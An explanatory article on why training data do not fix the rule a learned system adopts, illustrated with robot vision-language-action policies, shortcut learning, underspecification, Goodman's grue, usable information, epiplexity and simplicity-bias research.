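# What machine-learning systems learn from their training data, and why this is hard to know for robots

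## Robot policies, their training data, and what "learned" can mean

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses, together with any instruction, into the robot's next movements. In the systems described here, a neural network learns this function from recorded examples, without an engineer writing the rules. The result can differ from what the engineers intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from another part of their training data. The spoon task was in that data too. Neither the presence of a task in the training data nor good performance on familiar tasks shows which rule a policy has learned.

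### Training on examples

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network receives an input from the examples and produces an output. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the recorded answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the outputs come close to the recorded answers. Nobody writes down the rule that now links input to output, and the finished parameters come with no description of it.

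For robots, the training examples come from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task, usually with a person steering the robot by remote control. Each recording stores the camera images, joint positions and movement commands at each moment, along with a line of text naming the task. Each moment is a separate training example. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy on about 22,900 recordings containing 10.6 million frames, or roughly 460 frames per recording.

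Imitation learning fits a policy to such demonstrations. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, D for the set of demonstrations, o for the observation at time t, ℓ for the instruction and a for the actions recorded over a short period starting at t. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the sensor readings and the instruction. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded or for why the person moved as they did. If someone reaches for a spoon, the record is the same whether they did so because the instruction names it or because nothing else is on the table.

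After training, researchers let the policy attempt tasks by itself. Each attempt is called a rollout and ends when the policy succeeds, fails or reaches a time limit. Most published results are success rates over multiple rollouts.

### From camera image to arm movement

Many general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their builders start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large quantities of images and text that can answer questions about a picture. They then train this model, called the backbone, on demonstrations so that it outputs robot actions. They use a pretrained model because robot recordings are scarce while images and text are plentiful, and a robot might benefit from knowledge of objects and words that its own demonstrations could never supply. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which adapted a backbone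 of 55 billion parameters to output robot actions as text. Backbones have since shrunk, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most of them between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

The model π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) shows how the parts work together. Suppose the robot stands at a table of used dishes and receives the instruction "put the plate in the bin". Two or three cameras, some mounted at the robot's wrists, each supply an image. An encoder divides each image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction are converted in a similar way. The 3-billion-parameter backbone processes the patches and words together, so its internal description of the plate can depend on the word "plate".

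A second, smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, produces the movement from the robot's joint angles and the backbone's internal results. It starts with random numbers for the next 50 actions and turns them into a coherent motion in ten steps, using a method called flow matching. During training, the engineers mix a recorded block of actions A with random noise ε as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The network learns the direction from the mixture towards the recorded motion. Starting from different noise can give different motions, which is useful because a person might reasonably pick up the same plate in several ways.

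The robot performs only the first 16 or 25 of the 50 actions, depending on the type of arm, which takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively. The cycle then starts again with fresh images. Computing a full block of 50 actions takes less than a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. While the arm is carrying out its actions, new camera images cannot alter the motion. If someone slides the plate aside, the arm keeps moving towards the old position until the policy receives the next set of images. Shukor and colleagues describe an even longer interval as typical, with the robot finishing the entire block before the policy receives a new observation.

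OpenVLA, an earlier open model, works more simply. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the model converts a single camera image and the instruction "put eggplant into pot" into seven numbers that describe a small movement of the robot's hand. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains how a language model can output such numbers. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 intervals and assigned each interval to one of the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary. The model could then choose a movement the same way it chooses the next word in a sentence, so the developers could use the standard training method for language models. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out that the model receives only the current image, so a failed grasp three seconds ago can influence its next action only if the effects of the failure are still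 visible.

### Datasets, a benchmark and four models

A few names recur throughout this research:

- Open X-Embodiment is a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories and many types of robot. *OpenVLA* counted more than 70 separate datasets and over 2 million recordings in 2024, while Xing and colleagues put the total at over one million. Developers generally train on a selection.
- DROID is a large collection of robot recordings whose makers set out to increase variety. The OpenVLA team added it to their training mixture at a weight of 10%, found that the model's predictions on it stayed inaccurate, and removed it for the final third of training.
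- LIBERO is a simulated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing policies. It has 40 tasks in four groups, and it supplies demonstrations for training as well as the tests. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report that VLAs fine-tuned on it succeed in over 90% of attempts.
- π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence, which trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, most of it the company's own, covering tasks such as folding laundry and clearing tables.
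- π0.5 builds on π0 and adds other kinds of training material, including captioned images from the web and spoken-style instructions from human supervisors. Its developers tested it in homes that were absent from the training data.
- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. Its code and parameters are public.
- SmolVLA, also public, has 450 million parameters and trained on recordings that hobbyists and laboratories had uploaded, most of them from inexpensive arms.

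### Like the training data, or unlike it

A factor is anything that can vary in a scene, such as the position of the cup or camera, the colour of the table, or the wording of the instruction. Whether a factor is relevant depends on the task. The colour of a cup matters when the instruction is "pick up the red cup", but not when it is "pick up the cup". Xing and colleagues define shortcut learning as a policy's reliance on task-irrelevant factors, and they trace it to training data in which an irrelevant factor and a relevant one vary together. If every spoon demonstration is filmed from one camera angle and every can demonstration from another, the angle predicts the correct movement as well as the instruction does, so a policy can take a shortcut by relying on the angle.

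The shortcut causes no trouble as long as conditions stay the same. Researchers call a situation in distribution if it is like the training data and out of distribution if it differs in a way that matters. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example from drone racing. Drones controlled by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to improve its score, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed them.

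A situation is rarely new in every respect. When π0.5 cleaned kitchens in new homes, the rooms and many of the objects were new, but its training had included the same kinds of chores. A situation can also combine familiar elements in a new way. To test this, Xing and colleagues trained policies on one range of camera angles paired with one set of object positions, and on a second range paired with a second set. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. A policy that infers an object's position from the camera angle fails this test, even though it has seen each angle and each position before.

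Ordinary evaluations rarely separate the elements in this way. Black and colleagues note in the *π0.5* paper that developers still typically test VLAs in surroundings that closely match the training data. A high success rate there is good evidence that the policy can perform the movements but weak evidence about what prompts them, because a policy that follows the camera angle would earn the same score as one that follows the instruction.

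### Contained, encoded, used

The claim that a robot "has learned what a sponge is" can mean that the training data contain the relevant information, that the trained network encodes it, or that the robot's behaviour uses it. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

The recordings determine what information the data contain before any training takes place. Shukor and colleagues found that some of the recordings they had gathered had task descriptions such as "Hold" or "Up", while others had an unfilled placeholder or no description at all. A policy could not learn from such text which object the person meant, whatever the training method. The team had another model write new descriptions from sample frames. Even when the data contain a piece of information, the network may not receive it. A demonstration records the order of events, but OpenVLA receives only one frame at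 a time, so its input doesn't include that order.

A trained network encodes a piece of information if an observer can read it from the internal state, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the object named in the instruction, from those numbers alone. The network uses the information if changing it changes what the robot does. To show this, researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering the instruction or the internal numbers and comparing the robot's movements.

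The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. A policy is trained on demonstrations in which a person always picks up the object named in the instruction, either a sponge or a cup. Whoever set the table habitually put that object on the left. After training, a tester puts the cup on the left and asks for the sponge. A probe can recover "sponge" from the policy's internal state, but the arm goes left and grasps the cup. Every recording included the object's name, and the network encoded it, but the movement depended on position. Something similar happens in real policies. Grant and colleagues could identify the category of prompt from the internal states of several VLAs with over 99% accuracy, although the prompt often had little effect on behaviour, to a degree that varied with the model and the task.

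The right repair also depends on which of these cases applies. If the recordings never establish which object the person meant, the developers need better labels or new recordings. In the invented case the labels were already correct, so rewriting them would change nothing. More demonstrations with the named object on the left would not help either, because they would fit both rules equally well. The developers would need demonstrations with the named object on the right, which would fit only one of the rules.

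Knowing what a network has learned matters more when its output is motion, because a person can discard a wrong label on a photograph, but a robot arm may move before anyone notices the mistake. The National Academies give the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object it has to move.

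## Why training data do not determine the rule a system learns

In the invented example of the sponge and the cup, two different rules fit every demonstration. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so the rule a system learns depends partly on something other than the examples.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a robot must choose whether to reach left or right based on five yes/no features: whether the cup is on the left, whether it is red, whether a lamp is on, whether a towel lies on the table, and whether the camera stands on the left. These features give 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. A rule assigns "left" or "right" to each input, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

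Each example with a new input eliminates exactly half of the rules that still fit. After 20 distinct examples, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit all the training data. They label the 12 unseen inputs in every possible way. For any one of those inputs, 2,048 rules give "left" and 2,048 give "right", so a vote among the 4,096 rules would always end in a tie.

Twenty thousand recordings of the same 20 situations still leave 4,096 possible rules, because repeated inputs don't rule any out. A test can rule some out only if it contains new inputs. If the developers test six of the 12 unseen inputs and the robot gets them all right, 64 rules still fit both the training data and the test results.

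Real inputs are much larger. A 10-by-10 picture of black or white pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) forms, far more than the number of frames in SmolVLA's training data.

### Grue and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem with emeralds in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Until the date arrives, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after it.

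Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it more artificial than "green", because which word needs a date depends on the words a person starts with. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Goodman's explanation for why people prefer "green" was that they rely on words that have served them well in past predictions. That is a fact about people's habits, and examining emeralds would not reveal it. The 4,096 rules include a counterpart of "grue": "reach towards the cup in the 20 situations already seen, and away from it in the other 12".

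David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, which became known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He showed that all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training set, if the average is taken over every rule that the world might follow, with equal weight on each. In the cup example, a neural network and a coin toss would each get six of the 12 unseen inputs right on average.

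Learning is still possible, because the theorem's equal weighting of rules is unrealistic. Almost all of the 4.3 billion rules are arbitrary tables in which similar situations have unrelated answers. People follow more regular rules when they put cups away, so a learner that expects the right kind of regularity can do much better than chance.

A learner might consider only rules based on a single feature, such as "reach left when the cup is on the left". There are ten of these, two for each feature. Any two of them agree on at most 16 of the 32 inputs, so at most one can fit 20 distinct examples. If the true rule is among the ten, the learner gets all 12 unseen inputs right. If the true rule depends on two features, the learner will make mistakes or find no rule that fits.

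This preference for single-feature rules is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Inductive bias in a neural network comes from, among other things, the arrangement of the layers, the starting values of the parameters and the optimisation procedure. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which biases networks have.

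Even a learner with a helpful bias needs varied examples. Suppose the person recording the demonstrations always had the lamp on when the cup was on the left and off when it was on the right. Only 16 of the 32 inputs could occur, however long the recording went on, and 65,536 rules would fit the data. The single-feature learner would still have two possible rules, one based on the cup's position and one based on whether the lamp was on.

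### The tank detector

A well-known story in machine learning has the same structure. In the version quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online discussion from 2011, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

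The story is poorly documented and probably a legend. Participants in the discussion traced it to a 1992 paper, but none of them produced an original study. One suggested an army data collection from 1993 as the source, but that is too late. Another found a 1998 web page warning that the story "might be apocryphal".

It still works as a thought experiment. Tank and weather make four combinations, and the researchers had photographed only two of them:

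| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank** | 100 photographs; both rules answer "tank" | No photographs; the rules disagree |
| **No tank** | No photographs; the rules disagree | 100 photographs; both rules answer "no tank" |

A single correctly labelled photograph of a tank in sunshine contradicts the weather rule. One might not be enough for training, because a large network could keep the weather rule and memorise the exception. Ten would be plenty for testing, because a network that detects tanks would get all ten right, one that detects the weather would get none right, and guessing would get all ten right only once in 1,024 tries.

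Researchers have to think of the weather before they can control for it, and the two groups of photographs might also have differed in the time of day or the roll of film. If the researchers toss a coin before each photograph to decide whether to include a tank, any one circumstance that the toss does not affect has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of matching the tank's presence in all 20 photographs, even if nobody has thought of it. However, a network can respond to a vast number of image properties, and some of them may match by luck in a small collection, so it helps to take more photographs in this way. The coin toss cannot separate a tank from its own effects, such as tracks in the mud.

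A case from 2021 shows why an ordinary test misses such rules. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* describes how researchers at MIT covered more and more of an image until only the smallest part that still gave a confident classification remained. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, stayed confident with 95% of the image missing and only a remnant that looks meaningless still visible, often at the borders. These remnants do predict the labels in that collection, so accuracy on its test images cannot expose the problem. The experiment shows that a remnant is enough for the network to classify an image confidently, but not that the network ignores the object when the whole picture is visible.

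### Equal scores, different behaviour

The 4,096 rules in the cup example are hypothetical, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that real training procedures can often arrive at different rules from the same data. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that developers keep back for testing.

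The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. In the standard model, the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once when D is 10, and under 5% when D is 2. D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which fit they got depended on the starting value of D.

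They then trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photo collection. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. On the ordinary test, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. The researchers found no clear correlation between a network's ordinary score and its score on the distorted images. Pairs of networks also disagreed on 51% of photographs in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

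Language models varied in a similar way. The team produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that rated how similar two sentences were. All of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so the versions relied on gender to very different degrees. The architecture and the data were the same each time, so neither forced any version to rely on gender so heavily.

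The seed explains only part of the failure, though. All 50 image classifiers lost more than 50 points on the pixelated photographs, and they differed from one another by much less than that. The experiment varied little besides the seed, so it probably understates how many different rules the same data allow.

Repeated training runs can agree on a wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks reflect the doctor's judgement, a network that uses them can predict the recorded diagnosis better than one that uses only the skin's appearance. Ordinary training produces a network that relies on the ink every time, so retraining with a new random seed would not reveal the mistake.

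### What a learner with limited computation can use

Counting rules treats all of them as equally easy to find and apply. Real learners have limited time and memory, so a dataset can contain information that they cannot use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an intercepted message contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but someone who cannot break the code can use almost none of that information.

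Their measure, usable information, makes the amount depend on who is trying to predict:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here X is the input, Y is the answer to predict, and 𝒱 is the set of predictors available to the learner. f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct answer y when it receives x. The negative logarithm of this probability is the predictor's penalty, which is zero bits if the probability is one and one bit if it is one half. H(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve, and H(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without the input. Usable information is H(Y | ∅) minus H(Y | X), the number of bits by which the input reduces the lowest average penalty.

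In the cup example, suppose the correct action is to reach left when either the cup is on the left or the lamp is on, but not both. All 32 inputs are equally likely. A predictor that can use only one feature can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, so its usable information is zero. A predictor that can combine two features gets every answer right and gains one bit. If an engineer adds a sixth feature that records whether exactly one of the two conditions holds, the single-feature predictor also gains one bit. Processing has made the information usable, although in Shannon's theory it cannot add any. If an input has no statistical connection to the answer, its usable information is zero for every learner, so no processing can recover a sensation that had no effect on the recordings.

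The same reasoning applies to probes, which are predictors trained to read information from a network's internal state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that this state can contain a lot of information about something in a form too complicated for a given predictor to use. A probe may therefore fail because of its own limits, even when the information is present.

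The measure also has a version for single examples, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates, and its value can be negative. Suppose a network that classifies photographs by the weather is given one of a tank in sunshine and assigns "tank" a probability of 0.1. Without the photograph, it would have assigned 0.5. The value for this photograph is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits. Averages over the original tank photographs would not show this loss, because none of those photographs shows a tank in sunshine.

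### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how well a learner can predict a chosen answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a learner has to absorb in order to predict the data. They also count the computation spent on training, whereas the measure from Xu and colleagues limits only the finished predictor. Their definition starts from the best program that can run within a time limit T:

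$$P^\star=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\,\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^\star|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)\big]$$

X is now the whole dataset, and 𝒫_T is the set of programs that can assign probabilities to it within the limit. |P| is the length of a program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write out the data using the program's predictions. The best program, P*, minimizes the total. Its length, S, is the epiplexity, and the rest of the total, H, measures what stays unpredictable.

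A sequence such as 010101 has low epiplexity because a very short program predicts it. A series of coin tosses also has low epiplexity, since no program can improve on guessing, and almost all of its information is counted in H. Epiplexity is high only when a long program improves predictions enough to offset its length.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much each one has absorbed. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss during training:

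$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big)$$

Zᵢ is the example at step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the finished network. If the losses on four examples are 9, 6, 4 and 4 bits, and the finished network's loss on each would be 4 bits, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Training on noise never lowers the loss, and training on a simple pattern lowers it at once, so the area is small in both cases. The researchers repeat the calculation for different network sizes and training lengths, then choose the combination with the smallest total within the computing budget.

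They describe this method as heuristic. Their more rigorous alternative trains a second network on examples the first one generates and adds up the differences between their predictions. It takes two to ten times as long and typically gives values several times smaller. The two methods tend to rank datasets similarly, though, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

One experiment used a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed table called rule 30 determined each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied the table four times, hid between zero and five cells of the starting row, and trained networks to predict the final row from the remaining cells. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the lowest achievable loss is h bits. The networks reached this limit in every case, but the computation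 required grew exponentially with h.

Estimated epiplexity rose as the number of hidden cells increased, even though the program that generated the data only applied rule 30 and deleted some cells. To predict well, the network had to work out what the deleted cells might have been, which the generating program never does. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the network tried all the possibilities and discarded those that conflicted with the part of the final row already revealed. They base this on the growth in computation, which is indirect evidence about the method the network learned.

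The paper also compares 5 billion tokens (small units of data) each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Images could still be useful to a robot, because the networks in this comparison had to predict the pixels themselves. For a policy, the relevant quantity would be the length of the best program for predicting actions from images. The paper defines a conditional form of epiplexity that could express this, but its experiments include no robot demonstrations.

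Both measures describe how much a learner can extract, but they do not identify the rule it learns. Finzi and colleagues caution that structure learned from high-epiplexity data may be irrelevant to a particular task. They trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board position first. Models trained on the board-first order, which had higher epiplexity, were better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles.

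In the tank photographs, a predictor that can only judge the weather and one that can only detect tanks each gain one bit of usable information about the label. The definition of epiplexity, however, selects the program with the smallest total length. A program that measures brightness predicts every label, as does one that recognises a camouflaged tank, but the brightness program is almost certainly shorter, so the definition would select the weather rule.

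## Which regularities neural networks learn, and whether they match human categories

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, so the rule the network ends up with depends partly on which regularities it learns first. The network may therefore not learn the weather rule, even though a search for the shortest program would select it.

### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this order for a network simple enough to solve on paper. Their deep linear network has two layers of weights that only multiply and add. A single layer could compute anything this network can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

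They split the statistical relationship between inputs and answers into independent patterns. Each pattern links inputs that go together to answers that go together, and its strength s measures how much of the relationship it accounts for. Let u be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far, which equals the product of the pattern's weights in the two layers. If these weights start out small and equal, then

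$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

Here τ sets the unit of time, u₀ is the starting value of u, and t₁/₂ is when u reaches half of s. Because the growth rate of u depends on u itself, learning starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as u nears s.

Suppose both weights start at 0.1, so u₀ is 0.01. The network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 in ln(399)/8, or about 0.75 time units, and half of a pattern of strength 1 in ln(99)/2, or about 2.3 time units. When it is halfway through the strong pattern, it has learned only 4% of the weak one. For comparison, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the solution for a single-layer network, which would learn half of each pattern in about 0.69 time units.

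The 2018 paper applies the theory to knowledge about living things. In a small version of its example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own. With the same starting value, the patterns work out as follows:

| Pattern | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
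| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones because more properties vary with the broad ones. Children tend to do the same. The network also makes temporary mistakes, which Saxe and colleagues compare to children's belief that worms have bones. For example, when it has learned that animals differ from plants but not yet how a canary differs from a salmon, its predictions partly extend the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. Its estimate that a salmon can fly rises from almost 0 to about 0.3 and then falls back.

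Real networks are not linear. In a simulation from the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network followed nearly the same learning curves, but the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, describes the order of learning differently. It summarises findings that networks first learn differences between the averages of classes, then correlations between pairs of input values, and only later more complicated statistics. Other work finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Researchers call all of these tendencies simplicity bias, although *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the definitions of simplicity behind them are not equivalent. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks tend to learn the most frequent patterns,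 whether or not they are simple, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple patterns common.

None of these definitions refers to what a person would find meaningful, so a shortcut can be as strong a pattern as the intended rule.

### One cue can block another

In the deep linear network, each pattern accounts for a different part of the answers. Learning one pattern does not change the error on the others, so the network eventually learns them all. But two cues that predict the same answer compete, because once learning one has removed most of the error, little error is left to drive learning about the other.

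With the usual loss for classifiers, an example's influence on the parameters is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With two possible answers, p starts at about 0.5. If an easy cue raises it to 0.99, the example's influence falls to about a fiftieth of its original value. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, which determines how the optimisation procedure changes each parameter.

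*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simple demonstration. A network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, it needed both the horizontal and the vertical position, and it used both. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

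The same thing can happen with photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but every network they trained relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle with the other kind did not change the answer. Larger networks and groups of networks behaved the same way. However, the 2026 paper reports that networks can be made to use the vehicles by a method that picks out the networks' most important components.

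*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that an easy cue can keep a neural network from learning a harder one. The inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is a shortcut that matches the answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. A two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, the network then gets almost every example right where the shortcut matches the answer, and almost every example wrong where it doesn't. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the correct rule had the shortcut been absent.

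When the fraction of exceptions, λ, was large enough, some of the network's units began to learn the correct rule after about 500 steps in simulations with 100 values per input. In an idealised calculation for a single unit that has already learned the shortcut, the unit's response to the correct rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. Other units in the simulated network kept following the shortcut, so a network can pass a test of the correct rule and still contain the shortcut.

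### Available cues and predictive cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that make a network more likely to rely on a cue: predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the answer, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. A large patch of background is more available than a small object in front of it because the background covers more pixels.

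The researchers generated data with two cues and controlled how predictive each cue was and how much it was amplified in the input. The intended cue was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was less predictive but amplified. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, because that classifier may use both cues, so some reliance on the shortcut is not a mistake. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At an amplification of 64 and a predictivity of 85%, deeper networks showed more of this bias. Networks without nonlinear units showed much less.

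They also derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer networks. It uses a cue's availability, a, and the distance μ, in standard deviations, from the cue's average value in either class to the midpoint between the two class averages. For a predictivity of 90%, μ is 1.28, and for 85% it is 1.04. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, favours the more available cue if that cue also has the larger product aμ. If the intended cue is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the network favours the shortcut once it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could be negligible at that ratio. The same analysis finds no bias in networks without nonlinear units.

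Natural images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to distinguish land birds from water birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers made the birds larger or removed the colour from the backgrounds. Texture is another highly available cue. Networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape, so a network might mistake a wrinkled, hairless cat for an elephant.

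Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct answer. The paper's measure could also miss a second shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the first. A developer who finds and removes the most available shortcut may therefore leave another one in place.

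### The amount of data and the optimiser

Which cue a network prefers can change as the dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with a version of the total description length that also underlies epiplexity. For a candidate rule p and N examples, the cost is

$$C(p)=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the rule's length in bits, and D(p) is how many more bits per example it needs than the best possible predictor. In this theory, the learner picks the rule with the lowest score.

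As an example with invented values, suppose there are three rules for classifying pictures of digits. Judging by colour takes 100 bits plus 0.3 bits per example, and judging by shape takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per example. The third rule uses memorised small watermarks that reveal where each picture came from, and takes 10,000 bits and none per example. Colour takes the fewest bits up to 4,500 examples, shape from there to 90,000, and the watermarks beyond that. Adding data therefore first replaces a simple shortcut with shape, and later replaces shape with a more complicated shortcut.

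Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with colours and watermarks of this kind. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, and predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would start relying on a different cue. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 across their experiments. However, the networks changed cues gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate cues, which is rarely true of ordinary photographs.

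The formula shows why more of the same data would not have fixed the tank detector. D is zero for both the weather rule and the tank rule, so the formula separates them only by their difference in L, which is the same for a hundred photographs as for a million. Adding photographs of tanks in sunshine makes D positive for the weather rule, so the formula favours the tank rule once the dataset is large enough.

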